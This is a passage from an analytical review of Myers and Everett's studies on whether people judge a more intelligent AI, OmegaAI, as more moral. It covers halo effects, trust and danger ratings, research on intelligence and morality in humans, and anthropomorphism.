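| Study 2a | +1.26 (motivation) | +1.97 | -0.11 | – | – | – |
| Study 2b | +1.75 (motivation) | +2.04 | -0.37 | – | – | – |

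### Does morality raise intelligence more than the reverse?

Myers and Everett argue that a halo can't be the whole explanation because morality raised ratings of intelligence more than intelligence raised ratings of morality. They take a halo to mean that a rise in one trait produces a corresponding rise in any other. Thorndike's complaint that ratings were too even gives this definition some support, but his own correlations varied, and a global impression can give some traits more weight than others.

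Warmth counted for more than competence in people's overall evaluations of others in the research that Fiske and colleagues reviewed. If the same is true of machines, evidence that a machine is moral should improve people's overall impression of it more than equally strong evidence that it is intelligent. A halo effect could then produce the asymmetry that Myers and Everett offer as evidence against it.

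For AI, the asymmetry is also inconsistent. In Study 1a, higher intelligence raised OmegaAI's morality rating by 0.94, while higher morality raised its intelligence rating by 0.61. The figures were 1.11 and 0.99 in Study 1b. In Pilot C, both effects were small and did not differ significantly. Only Pilot D clearly fits the claim, with morality ratings rising by 0.44 and intelligence ratings by 1.58.

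The description of OmegaAI in Pilot D probably explains much of that pilot's result. Participants read that OmegaAI had gained in "ethical or moral understanding" and had become better at considering moral problems and recognising which actions would avoid harm. Those are intellectual achievements, so the description gave participants direct evidence of intelligence. In Pilot C, OmegaAI instead became better at "making morally good decisions, caring about human's welfare, and avoiding causing harm", and its intelligence rating rose by only 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Participants in Pilot C had also rated its intelligence much higher at the start (4.90, against 2.84 in Pilot D), so the rating had less room to rise.

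The result also depends partly on the question asked. When participants in Pilot C compared OmegaAI with a human, morality raised its relative intelligence rating by 0.64, while intelligence raised its relative morality rating by 0.23. For the same kind of comparison in Studies 1a and 1b, neither effect was clearly larger.

In their main paper, Myers and Everett support the asymmetry with a test from Study 1b, reporting that morality had the larger effect by 0.33 of a point. That number appears to describe only Tom, the human target. When a regression allows an effect to differ between humans and AI, the main coefficient gives the effect for whichever target is the reference category. Tom's intelligence rating rose by 0.55 after he became more moral, and his morality rating rose by 0.23 after he became more intelligent. The difference of 0.32 almost exactly matches the reported 0.33. The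 adjustment for AI was 0.46 in the opposite direction, so for the AI, intelligence had the larger effect.

The asymmetry is more convincing for Tom. In Study 1a, his intelligence rating rose by 1.43, from 3.81 when he had very low morality to 5.24 when he had very high morality. The effect of his intelligence on his morality rating was 0.60. Myers and Everett connect this to Stellar and Willer's earlier finding that people rated those who had acted immorally as less competent, even though they said moral character should have no bearing on job performance. Low morality reduced OmegaAI's intelligence rating less. Participants still rated the immoral version's intelligence at 4.69, above the middle of the scale.

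### Competence and motivation under a halo

Myers and Everett also point out that intelligence raised ratings of OmegaAI's moral competence more than ratings of its moral motivation. They think this shows that people make distinctions a halo effect would blur. But b(competence) could be larger than b(motivation), perhaps because people find it easier to imagine a machine knowing a norm than caring about one.

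Moral competence also depends partly on intelligence, so participants could rate a more intelligent AI higher on it without forming an overall impression. We would therefore expect the extra rise in competence ratings if a halo effect combined with ordinary reasoning about ability. The rise would count against a halo effect only if the halo had to be the sole cause and had to affect all traits equally.

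Myers and Everett also point to differences between Tom and OmegaAI, but a similar reply applies, since a good impression could have different weights for a person and a machine. But a defender of the halo explanation can't keep adding new weights for every result, because with enough of them the explanation would fit any set of ratings. The trust and danger ratings are more useful because both kinds of news changed the ratings of the same AI, and the model limits how those changes can be related.

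### Greater trust without less danger

In Study 1a, higher intelligence raised trust in OmegaAI by 1.59 points and higher morality raised it by 1.58. If a halo effect alone explains these increases, both descriptions must have improved the overall impression of OmegaAI by almost the same amount. Yet higher morality reduced OmegaAI's danger rating by 0.68, while higher intelligence left it almost unchanged, at 4.38 in one group and 4.39 in the other.

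The gap between the two effects on danger is about twice its standard error, according to a rough calculation from the published group sizes and standard deviations. That alone would be modest evidence, but Study 1b gives the same result more clearly. In that study, higher intelligence raised trust by 1.80, almost as much as higher morality did (2.10). Higher intelligence also increased danger by 0.02, whereas it would have reduced danger by about 1.1 points if the changes in danger had been proportional to the changes in trust.

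Pilot C is even harder to explain by a halo effect alone. The breakthrough that made OmegaAI superintelligent raised its morality rating by 0.24, lowered trust by 0.18 and raised danger by 0.83. If a single good or bad impression drove all the ratings, OmegaAI could not have seemed both more moral and more dangerous. The fall in trust is weak evidence, because the data were about equally likely with or without a real change. The rise in danger has much stronger support and is the clearest effect of intelligence on danger in any of the nine studies. Myers and Everett overlook Pilot C when they say that intelligence increased trust across all the studies, although they report the fall in their supplement.

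The simplest explanation is that people think a more capable machine can do more damage. Myers and Everett cite earlier studies in which capable robots seemed threatening to people's safety, resources and identity. Readers in Pilot C could have thought superintelligent OmegaAI slightly better behaved than the original and still worried more about what would happen if it misbehaved.

This direct effect of capability is also why the danger ratings don't rule out a halo altogether. The change in danger would be

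a(i) × b(danger) + c(i),

where c(i) is any direct effect of the news on danger. Suppose that news about morality had no direct effect in Study 1a. The halo would then account for the whole reduction of 0.68, and because trust rose equally in both cases, it should have produced the same reduction after news about intelligence. A direct increase of 0.69 from greater capability would have cancelled it out. Such an increase is plausible, given that danger rose by 0.83 in Pilot C and 0.89 in Pilot D.

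But news about OmegaAI's morality almost certainly did affect the danger ratings directly. Myers and Everett defined morality partly as caring about others and avoiding causing them harm, so participants who read that OmegaAI was highly moral were in effect told that it was less dangerous. The results of Study 1a are compatible with this direct effect explaining the entire reduction in danger ratings, with a halo explaining all of it, or with any mix of the two.

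The nearly equal gains in trust (1.59 and 1.58) could also have separate causes. People may trust an intelligent machine because it is likely to get things right, and a moral one because it is unlikely to deceive them. Research that treats performance and morality as two foundations of trust supports this possibility. The similarity of the gains would then be a coincidence rather than evidence of a global impression.

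### Why danger rose in some studies and not in others

The effect of OmegaAI's intelligence on how dangerous people rate it varies widely between studies. To explain this, Myers and Everett propose that greater capability makes OmegaAI seem more dangerous, while the moral motivation people infer from its intelligence makes it seem less so. If they are right, inferring morality from intelligence could make people worry less about powerful AI than they otherwise would.

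Study 3 gives this account limited support. Participants who expected a larger rise in moral motivation tended to expect a smaller rise in danger, even after controlling for moral competence. But the relationship was only just significant (p = .038), and the study didn't vary motivation independently, so it can't establish that expecting better motives reduced fear.

The average danger ratings suggest that people also consider a very unintelligent AI dangerous, an influence Myers and Everett don't discuss. In Studies 1a to 2b, the versions of OmegaAI with very low intelligence scored between 4.38 and 4.68 for danger. The original versions in Pilots C and D, which were closer to existing chatbots, scored only about 4. In Pilot B, the system that failed the vaccine test scored 4.39, slightly more than the successful one at 4.07, perhaps because a machine that gives bad medical advice could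 hurt someone through incompetence.

Making a very unintelligent system smarter would therefore remove danger from incompetence but add danger from capability, so the average danger rating might hardly change. An ordinary chatbot is less incompetent to begin with, so making it more capable would mostly add danger. These comparisons are between different participants who read different descriptions, and Pilot D fits imperfectly because its original system was also rated low in intelligence. Still, this explanation could account for the unchanged danger ratings in Studies 1a and 1b without assuming that greater intelligence made OmegaAI's motives seem better.

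The form of the question also appears to matter. In Study 2b, OmegaAI's average danger rating fell by 0.37 after it became superintelligent, although the evidence for a fall was inconclusive. Participants in Study 3 read a similar story but reported the change directly, on a slider from -50 to 50. On average, they expected danger to rise by 12.80 and trust by 18.05. Someone asked how a breakthrough has affected danger may think mainly of OmegaAI's new powers and forget how risky its earlier incompetence was. Participants also disagreed widely about the change in danger, with a standard deviation of 27.69, more than double the average.

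Participants in Study 3 expected both trust and danger to rise, so danger is not simply the opposite of trust. The Trust in Automation Scale, a widely used questionnaire, combines agreement that a system is trustworthy with disagreement that its actions will have harmful results. Myers and Everett warn against treating the two as interchangeable, and a combined score would have hidden much of what these participants thought.

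### A discrepancy in the danger ratings for Tom

Myers and Everett argue against a simple halo effect by saying that higher intelligence reduced perceived danger for humans but not for AI in Study 1a. Their own data do not support this, because their supplementary table shows that the danger rating for Tom, the human, rose from 3.18 to 3.40 with higher intelligence. The increase is small enough to be due to chance (p = .279), but it is not evidence of a decrease.

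Tom's danger rating did not fall in any of the later studies either. It rose from 3.34 to 3.98 in Study 1b, from 3.65 to 4.10 in Study 2a and from 3.33 to 3.87 in Study 2b. In Study 3, participants expected it to increase by 4.23 on the slider. Myers and Everett correctly report the rise in Study 1b elsewhere in their paper, so in their statement about Study 1a they may have misread the statistical interaction between intelligence, morality and target. Morality reduced Tom's danger rating from 4.54 to 1.98, and this very large effect could account for most of the interaction.

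The ratings of Tom, a human, strengthen the case against a pure halo effect. In Study 1a, higher intelligence raised trust in him by 0.67 points, while higher morality raised it by 4.00. If intelligence affected trust and danger in the same proportion as morality did, as a pure halo effect would predict, it should have lowered his danger rating by about 0.4. In Study 1b, after Tom became more intelligent, trust in him rose by 0.24 and his danger rating rose by 0.64. People can apparently think that a clever person is both a little more trustworthy and more dangerous, so this combination is not unique to machines.

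A regression in Study 3 supports the same conclusion. Participants who expected a larger gain in moral motivation also expected a larger gain in trust. With motivation held constant, however, those who expected a larger gain in moral competence expected less trust. If both moral ratings merely reflected one favourable impression, each should be positively related to trust. The negative result is only just significant (p = .035), and depending on how Myers and Everett set up the regression, it may describe Tom more than OmegaAI. The result may mean that people distrust someone who understands right and wrong very well but doesn't care about it.

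### Halo-like judgements of robots and chatbots

Recent experiments with other machines show that one favourable or human-like sign can affect many judgements, though not necessarily because the machine seems good. In *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* (Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues, 2026), participants watched short videos of robots that did not look human. Each of the five experiments tested one kind of behaviour: affecting the surroundings, reaching a goal by different routes, acting efficiently, learning from experience, or adapting to the situation. In each, participants saw five videos of a robot that displayed the behaviour and five of one that did not, then answered questionnaires about qualities such as the robots' agency, capacity for experience and intelligence.

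Any one of the five behaviours was enough to make people attribute more of a self to the robot. It also led them to perceive most of the other characteristics, including ones the videos were not designed to show. Pohl and colleagues compare this to a halo effect and say that people infer the whole from a part.

The result resembles the model of a pure halo, except that the robot's behaviour seems to have strengthened an impression that it had a mind rather than that it was good. Higher intelligence might similarly make OmegaAI seem more like something that can care at all. It could then seem more capable of malice too, which would fit the higher danger ratings in the pilots. Pohl and colleagues did not set out to measure whether people considered the robots morally good, so their findings leave this explanation possible but untested.

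A favourable impression of an AI's social abilities can also make people more likely to take its advice. Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, asked 462 working adults to judge six times which of two populations was larger. After each answer, an AI recommended the other option. It used neutral language with half the participants. With the rest, it acknowledged their point of view, called their initial answer understandable and gave its advice in a more personal way.

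The attentive version was more persuasive, whether its advice was right or wrong. Participants who started with the correct answer had about 1.5 times the odds of abandoning it, and those who started with the wrong answer had 1.8 times the odds of correcting it. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant. Sounding attentive is no evidence that an AI knows the size of a population, so participants gave weight to something irrelevant.

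Mizrak and colleagues suggest that participants inferred knowledge from social understanding. This is roughly the reverse of inferring morality from intelligence, and it has a precedent in judgements of people. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students considered a lecturer a more effective teacher if they had heard he was warm than if they had heard he was cold. But the attentive AI also flattered participants about their first answers, and they may have changed their minds out of politeness or because its longer messages seemed more persuasive. Mizrak and colleagues measured participants' beliefs about its reliability only after the advice, and they caution that this can't show which came first.

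An earlier experiment with 410 participants suggests a limit to any halo around chatbots. People who credited a language model with more intelligence-related mental abilities were more willing to accept its advice, but those who credited it with more capacity for experience were not. A generally favourable impression of the model's mind should have made both groups more willing. Participants seem to have considered which abilities were relevant to good advice. Similarly, Myers and Everett's participants could think OmegaAI more moral after a breakthrough and still think its new abilities made it more dangerous.

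## Do people think intelligent humans are more moral, and are they?

Anthropomorphic bias can explain OmegaAI's moral ratings only if people already infer good character from intelligence in humans and then apply the same belief to a machine. The belief need not be true, but it has to cover the kind of intelligence that Myers and Everett described, which was mostly reasoning and problem-solving.

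### How closely people connect the two

The undergraduates who sorted traits in a 1968 study by Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan seem to have thought that an intelligent person was somewhat more likely to be a good one. *Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.43 between social and intellectual qualities in that study, and cites a figure of 0.49 from a 2008 study by Suitner and Maass. Psychologists often cite the 1968 study as evidence that people keep the two qualities apart, because the two axes on its map of traits were nearly at right angles. A right angle would mean no correlation, while a correlation of 0.43 corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees.

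In five studies with 7,972 participants, *Four Facets of Social Evaluation* (Koch, Smith and colleagues) tested a measure that separates morality from friendliness, and ability from assertiveness. A correlation between morality and ability on that measure would show more directly than the 1968 figure, which also covers friendliness, whether people think intelligent humans are more moral.

### Bad character as a sign of incompetence

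Correlations can't show whether learning about one quality changes people's view of the other. Stellar and Willer tested this experimentally by telling participants about someone's morality and measuring how competent he seemed. The opposite effect, of perceived competence on perceived morality, is the one that matters for OmegaAI.

They first asked 98 American adults whether a man's private misconduct indicated how competent he was likely to be at his job. Participants considered a waiter who had shoplifted, an engineer who neglected an elderly parent and a doctor who cheated on his wife. In all three cases, 82% said it did not. When asked about people in general, 80% said that immoral behaviour in private life reveals nothing about competence at work.

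Other participants then judged particular people and answered very differently. The table gives the average competence ratings in the six studies that compared separate groups.

| Study | Participants | What they learned about the target | Scale | Immoral target | Moral target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | 490 | Private misconduct or good conduct | 0 to 10 | 4.57 | 7.40 |
| 2 | 150 | Cheated in an experiment or refused to | 1 to 10 | 5.64 | 6.75 |
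| 3 | 190 | One bad or good act | 1 to 7 | 3.13 | 5.34 |
| 4 | 195 | Kept all the money in a trust game or shared it | 1 to 10 | 5.23 | 8.16 |
| 5 | 193 | Low or high morality ratings from co-workers | 1 to 10 | 5.28 | 6.27 |
| 6 | 205 | Low or high morality ratings from co-workers | 1 to 10 | 5.56 | 6.44 |

In Study 1b, some participants instead read that the man had either failed to learn a skill, such as swimming or painting, or learned it quickly. This hardly affected how good they thought he was at his job (6.29 against 6.63). Theft or infidelity therefore hurt his professional reputation more than failing to learn a skill did.

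In Stellar and Willer's studies of their "inept sinner" hypothesis, good behaviour sometimes raised competence ratings, but bad behaviour had a larger effect. In Study 1b, participants rated men who had behaved badly 1.72 points less competent than men who had failed to learn a skill, and men who had behaved well 0.77 points more competent than men who had learned one quickly. In Study 2, participants rated a man who refused to cheat no more competent than a man about whom they had no moral information, but they rated a man who cheated more than a point lower.

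The experiments are weak evidence that people believe intelligent people are moral, because participants reasoned mainly from bad character to incompetence. If immoral people tend to be incompetent, competent people must be less likely to be immoral, but this second inference can be much weaker than the first. Suppose 10 people in 100 are dishonest, and 8 of those 10 are incompetent, compared with 30 of the 90 honest people. Learning that someone is dishonest raises the chance that they are incompetent from 38% to 80%, while learning that someone is competent lowers the chance that they are dishonest only from 10% to about 3%.

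### Social intelligence and general intelligence

Stellar and Willer think people connect morality to competence through social intelligence, the ability to understand others and handle complicated social situations. Someone who lies or steals may seem not to understand how other people feel or how his behaviour will affect his reputation. Since most jobs involve other people, he then seems less competent in general.

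In Study 5, participants guessed how the man would score on tests of social intelligence, an IQ test, and the math and verbal sections of a graduate school admissions exam. Their guesses about social intelligence helped explain why the immoral man seemed less competent, but their guesses about general intelligence did not. If this is right, people associate morality with tact and insight more than with reasoning power, and OmegaAI's results on a range of intelligence tests would not obviously trigger that association.

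The evidence for social intelligence is not strong, however. In Study 5, its role was no longer statistically significant once Stellar and Willer controlled for general intelligence. In Study 4, participants predicted how well the man would do at building a tower, either alone or with three other people. His selfishness should have mattered more in the group, but it affected the two predictions about equally. In Study 6, Stellar and Willer told some participants that the man was highly socially intelligent, and among them the immoral and moral versions no longer differed significantly in competence (6.28 against 6.58). They conclude that the information eliminated the effect of immorality. But the effect was not significantly smaller with the information than without it (p = .25), so the result is only suggestive.

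People may also include some morality in what they mean by intelligence. For example, the social intelligence scale that Stellar and Willer used in Study 4, which Kosmitzki and John developed in 1993, includes being fair, warm and caring. But social intelligence still helped to explain Stellar and Willer's result after they removed the most obviously moral items, so the overlap in meaning does not fully explain it.

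Not every social skill is a virtue, though. In research across five countries that Stellar and Willer cite, people counted assertiveness and not being shy or gullible as parts of competence, and a successful swindler has all of these traits. The inference from intelligence to morality should be stronger, and partly a matter of definition, where the everyday idea of intelligence includes responsibility towards others. Stellar and Willer studied only Americans and call for tests in other cultures, and the people who rated OmegaAI were all British. Myers and Everett's later studies defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve goals, so participants who accepted that definition could not have inferred moral motivation from the meaning of the word.

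### Clever and cold

People can also take the same behaviour as a sign of high ability and low morality. In six studies for a doctoral dissertation, Rom examined how people judge someone by their answer to a moral dilemma. Participants saw someone who refused to harm anyone as warm and moral but rather incompetent, and someone who accepted harm for a better overall outcome as competent but cold and immoral.

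People also don't have to regard intelligence as good in itself. *When It's Bad to Be Friendly and Smart* argues that competence should be much less welcome in an immoral person, who can use it to carry out bad intentions. People who reason this way can easily imagine an intelligent villain, and will want to know about someone's character before admiring their ability.

### Superhuman intelligence in humans

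Myers and Everett cite one set of experiments as a possible exception to the usual link. *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) described people with brain implants that improved their memory, general intelligence or emotional stability. Across six experiments, participants generally approved of implants that treated a disorder or even brought someone up to the best human performance, but they were more opposed to implants that took someone beyond it.

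Koverola and colleagues describe their measures as overall approval, perceived fairness and dehumanisation, which means seeing someone as less than fully human. Someone can disapprove of an implant without thinking that the person who has it is dishonest or cruel. Dehumanisation is closer to a judgement of the person, but it is still not a rating of how moral they are. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence against a link between intelligence and morality than Myers and Everett imply when they say that people associated superhuman ability with immorality and dehumanisation.

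Myers and Everett suggest that people may judge natural intelligence differently from artificially enhanced intelligence. People did not object to every brain implant, but their opposition increased when the result exceeded human limits. Opposition was also stronger among people who were more prone to sexual disgust and those who cared more about the "binding" moral values of loyalty, authority and purity, while people who knew more science fiction were more accepting. This pattern suggests that people are uneasy about going beyond what is normal for humans more than about implants themselves. Most Americans also thought brain chips for better thinking would be bad for society, according to Pew Research Center's *Majority says brain chip implants for improved cognitive abilities would be bad* (2022).

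Some opposition to enhancement is unrelated to whether it is natural. In *How pills undermine skills* (2021), people objected to cognitive enhancement drugs in competitive situations because they thought taking them was unfair, even when the drugs were legal, affordable and available to everyone. Those who objected gave the winner's skill less credit for the victory. Separately, people who valued purity highly tended to condemn users whether enhancement was common or rare, according to an extract on the website Ethical Psychology (2021).

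A direct test would compare a born genius with someone who reached the same level through technology. Myers and Everett's studies come fairly close. In one, Tom was naturally intelligent, and in another, he took a pill that made him "intelligent at a super-human level". His moral rating still rose after the pill, but by less than half the difference between the naturally intelligent and unintelligent versions. Unease about enhancement could explain the smaller effect, as could differences in the studies' designs.

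These objections to enhancing humans would not easily apply to OmegaAI. It has no body to violate, no unenhanced rivals to cheat, and no natural level of intelligence to exceed. If people applied their whole attitude toward enhanced humans to OmegaAI, its breakthrough should have made it seem less moral, but it seemed more moral in every augmentation study.

### Do intelligent people behave better?

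Many studies link intelligence to helpful behaviour. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* reviews several of them. People with better verbal ability were more likely to give to charity and gave more, even after researchers controlled for income, wealth and education. People with higher mathematical or verbal ability also did more voluntary and community work.

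The same review cites a meta-analysis of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at American colleges. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more for every additional 100 points in their college's average score on the SAT admissions test. The meta-analysis compares colleges, not individual students, so differences in wealth or culture between the colleges could explain the result.

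In studies of individuals, intelligent players look more calculating. According to the literature review in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, Yamagishi and colleagues found that people who made purely self-interested choices tended to have higher IQs. The most consistently self-interested of them might behave selfishly only when they expected no future consequences. Proto and colleagues found that more intelligent groups did not cooperate more in the first rounds of a repeated game, but seemed better at learning to return their partners' cooperation. The groups did not differ significantly when the game was less likely to continue. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found that individual ability did not predict cooperation, although pairs with higher average ability cooperated more.

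An intelligent player may therefore cooperate because he predicts that it will benefit him. Predicting well is part of moral competence, but it is little evidence of whether he cares what happens to his partner. Someone who had noticed that clever colleagues were reliable could reasonably expect them to keep an agreement, but would be rash to expect the same if nobody could find out that they broke it and they would not work together again.

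The answer also depends on the measure used. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* compares people's reasoning and empathic abilities with several kinds of altruism. Both abilities mostly correlated positively with attitudes and behaviour that favoured helping people impartially and effectively, though many correlations were not significant. The connection was strongest among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The relationship was often weaker, and sometimes negative, for general measures of everyday helpfulness. Those measures relied on self-reports, which may be less accurate than behaviour in a task.

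*What Childhood Leaves Behind* uses data from 24,140 people in the United Kingdom to challenge the idea that cognitive ability predicts socially beneficial traits equally in everyone. It measured trust in other people, which is not the same as being trustworthy. The relationship between ability and trust depended on how disadvantaged people had been as children, and it was much weaker in lower-income countries than in high-income ones, according to the University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life*. One explanation the university offers is that people in unstable surroundings have fewer chances to learn that trusting others is worthwhile.

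Babić Čikeš and Tomašić Humer (2023), in *Ability and Trait Emotional Intelligence*, gave 331 university students two tests of emotional intelligence, which is closely related to social intelligence, and also asked them to rate their own. Students who rated themselves highly reported helping others more, but test scores did not correlate with reported helping. The positive result could partly reflect how students see themselves, since people who think well of their emotional skills may also think well of their generosity.

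### Intelligence and moral values

Intelligent people do not appear to answer moral dilemmas differently from other people either. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies of sacrificial dilemmas, where harming one person would save several others. Participants' intelligence was unrelated to whether they chose the option with the best overall consequences. Rom's participants had judged someone who accepted such harm to be more competent, so popular opinion about intelligent people looks mistaken on this point.

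Large surveys of values give conflicting results. *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values* (Anglim and Marty, 2024) analysed tests that 15,552 Australian adults took when applying for jobs. More intelligent applicants placed more importance on benevolence (concern for the people close to them) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). They placed less importance on tradition, conformity and security. Applicants had a reason to present themselves well, and the more intelligent ones may have been better at guessing what an employer wanted.

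In Britain, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates found a negative relationship between cognitive ability and the strength of people's moral foundations, the broad concerns on which they base judgements of right and wrong. They published the finding in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, which Dolan (2025) covered in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*. Zakharin and Bates measured six foundations: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity.

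In their first study, 802 people filled in a questionnaire about these concerns, and 463 of them took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. In a second, preregistered study, 857 new participants completed both in one session. In both studies, people who scored higher on the reasoning tests endorsed all six foundations less strongly, including care and equality. The relationships were modest and similar for men and women.

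These findings don't show that intelligent people behave worse. Zakharin and Bates didn't measure behaviour, and someone can be kind but cautious about endorsing general moral statements. Perhaps analytical people are less willing to agree strongly with any broad statement, which might also help to reconcile the British and Australian results. Researchers often score the questionnaire that Anglim and Marty used by comparing each value with the person's own average, so someone who agrees less with everything can still score high on benevolence. The results in *Bound together for God and country*, by Reynolds, Makhanova and colleagues, don't exactly match either study. Less analytical thinkers endorsed the binding foundations more strongly, but not the others. However, the study was about thinking style, which is different from ability.

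### Whether people could project this belief

Myers and Everett say it may be reasonable to expect more intelligent humans to be more moral, but a mistake to expect the same of machines. The evidence gives only limited support to the expectation about humans. More intelligent people are sometimes more generous and cooperative, but the relationship depends on the measure and the setting, and they can be less likely to endorse moral values. The most plausible link is that intelligent people are better at seeing when cooperation will benefit them, which concerns competence more than motivation.

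The belief that intelligent people are more moral could influence judgements of OmegaAI even if it is inaccurate, as long as enough people hold it. The correlations in judgements of humans are larger than those Myers and Everett found for AI before the breakthroughs in Pilots C and D, so the human pattern is strong enough to be a plausible source of the AI one. But the human pattern is far from uniform, since ruthlessness can make someone seem more competent. The best experiments also show that people draw conclusions about competence from bad character, whereas participants who read OmegaAI's test results judged its character from its competence.

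It is also unclear whether people actually believe that intelligent humans are more moral. Most of Stellar and Willer's pilot participants denied that private morality was relevant to competence, yet similar participants then used it to judge competence. That looks more like an unnoticed influence than a theory about human nature. Stellar and Willer note that most researchers have treated the correlation between morality and competence as a halo effect, but they disagree, partly because immoral acts affected ratings of social traits more than other traits. However, a halo need not affect every trait equally. If the human pattern is a halo effect, people would not need to project anything onto OmegaAI. The same process could produce the same pattern whenever they judge a person or a machine to be intelligent.

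## Are people projecting a human pattern onto machines?

Even if people associate intelligence with good character in humans, they would still have to extend that association to machines. The best-known account of how this might happen is Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's three-factor theory of anthropomorphism (*On seeing human*, 2007). Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human characteristics, motives, intentions or emotions to nonhuman things.

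### How knowledge of humans reaches a machine

According to the theory, when people think about an unfamiliar agent, what they know about humans comes to mind first, and they apply it to the agent. They may then correct this judgement if they know something about how the agent works and have a reason to think harder. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article about this research, Epley explains the first step by saying that people have only a human lens for viewing the world. Features such as eyes or a voice make this step more likely because they trigger people's idea of what is human.

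Three factors affect how much people anthropomorphise. The first is the knowledge that comes to mind, which the theory calls elicited agent knowledge. The second is effectance motivation, the desire to predict, understand and control one's surroundings, which *Making meaning by seeing human* treats as a major determinant of anthropomorphism. Calling a computer fickle at least makes its behaviour seem understandable. The third is sociality motivation. Epley and colleagues predict that people who feel cut off from others will be more likely to see human qualities in nonhuman things.

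A participant who reads that OmegaAI is extremely intelligent might start by thinking of intelligent people and remembering them as mostly decent. To correct the resulting impression of OmegaAI, the participant would need some knowledge of how machines acquire goals, which the description didn't provide. Participants also have little reason to reconsider their answers in an online survey that pays less than a pound.

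The theory therefore predicts that people who know more about AI will make a weaker inference from intelligence to morality. Myers and Everett found little evidence of this. Pilot C was a partial exception, because participants who were more familiar with AI raised their moral ratings less after the breakthrough. But they did so whether OmegaAI had become more intelligent or more moral, so they may have doubted the whole story. There was no such difference in Pilot D, which was very similar. Familiarity is also a poor measure of the relevant knowledge, since someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing how its makers train it.

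People may treat a machine socially out of habits learned with other people, without believing that it is human. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon reported in 2000 that people apply social rules to computers. Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), who review this work in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds to robots*, note that even minimal interactions were enough.

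Baker and colleagues, however, doubt that people always start from the human case. In earlier experiments by Levin and colleagues, participants imagined that a person, a computer or a robot had chosen one of two objects on a table, and that the objects had then swapped places. Anyone who thinks the agent wanted a particular object should expect it to choose that object again in its new position. Participants distinguished sharply between the person and the two machines, and giving the robot a human form made no difference. They credited the robot with more of a goal only after paying close attention as it made a series of purposeful choices. In a related study, the people who answered fastest drew the sharpest distinctions, although the three-factor theory suggests that quick answers should be the most anthropomorphic.

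Baker and colleagues then tested whether mental conflict leads people to see more of a mind in a machine. In the first of their two experiments, 122 people wrote a few sentences on why someone might or might not believe in God, an exercise meant to unsettle some of them. They then watched a 34-second video of a robot that appeared to interact with an actress. In both experiments, people who reported more conflict attributed more of a mind to the robot. This is only a correlation, and being inclined to see a mind in the robot may have made people feel more conflicted. But the researchers suggest that a machine that performs surprisingly well could also make people reconsider. OmegaAI's breakthrough in the pilots was such a surprise, since it "vastly exceeded" its developers' expectations.

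### A borrowed rule or a more human machine

Anthropomorphic bias could therefore work in either of two ways, which Myers and Everett do not separate. People might still see OmegaAI as a machine but apply to it a rule of thumb they learned from people, that smarter usually means morally better. Or hearing about OmegaAI's intelligence might make it seem more human, so that people expect it to have some of the ordinary decency they expect of anyone.

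Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, distinguishes two kinds of error. Someone who says "My car is angry at me" makes a factual error, because a car can't be angry. Someone who concludes that a robot is friendly because it waved makes an inferential error, because a wave is too little evidence. Roughly speaking, seeing a human-like mind in OmegaAI would be a factual error if it has none, and applying a rule about people to it would be an inferential error.

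Placani also explains that people judge character partly from what others do and partly from what they seem to think and intend, so they don't normally judge the character of a thing without a mind. Once they attribute a mind to it, they can call it loyal or cruel. *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010) likewise connects seeing an agent as human-like with holding it accountable for its actions. Placani adds that a character judgement based on an attributed mind is badly supported, though not necessarily false.

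The two versions predict different results when some participants judge Tom and others judge OmegaAI. If people borrow a rule, intelligence should raise OmegaAI's moral rating about as much as Tom's, or less if they doubt the rule applies to machines. If intelligence instead makes OmegaAI seem more human, its rating should move towards Tom's. OmegaAI's rating could then rise much more than Tom's, because people rate machines as much less moral than humans to begin with.

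### Tom and OmegaAI side by side

The table shows the effect of higher intelligence on each target, calculated from the averages in Myers and Everett's supplement. Study 3 used the slider from -50 to 50, and the other studies used scales from 1 to 7. The last column shows whether the effects on the two targets differed reliably.

| Study | Rating | Change for OmegaAI | Change for Tom | d for OmegaAI | d for Tom | Difference between targets |
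|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Morality | +0.94 | +0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 | p = .16 |
| 1b | Morality | +1.11 | +0.23 | 0.78 | 0.17 | p < .001 |
| 2a | Moral motivation | +1.26 | +0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | Not significant |
| 2b | Moral motivation | +1.75 | +0.84 | 1.07 | 0.56 | p < .001 |
| 3 | Moral motivation | +14.19 | +11.81 | 0.92 | 0.89 | p = .115 |
| 2a | Moral competence | +1.93 | +2.59 | 1.55 | 2.50 | p = .007 |
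| 2b | Moral competence | +2.51 | +2.41 | 1.52 | 1.54 | p = .56 |
| 3 | Moral competence | +19.45 | +19.19 | 1.25 | 1.23 | p = .876 |

Ratings of morality and moral motivation rose more for OmegaAI in all five studies, but the difference was reliable only in Studies 1b and 2b. The other three results do not show that the effects were equal; Study 1a, for example, is compatible with an advantage for OmegaAI of up to about 0.8 of a point. A rough combination of the tests from Studies 1a, 2a and 3 suggests that three differences this consistent would occur only about 1% of the time if intelligence affected both targets equally.

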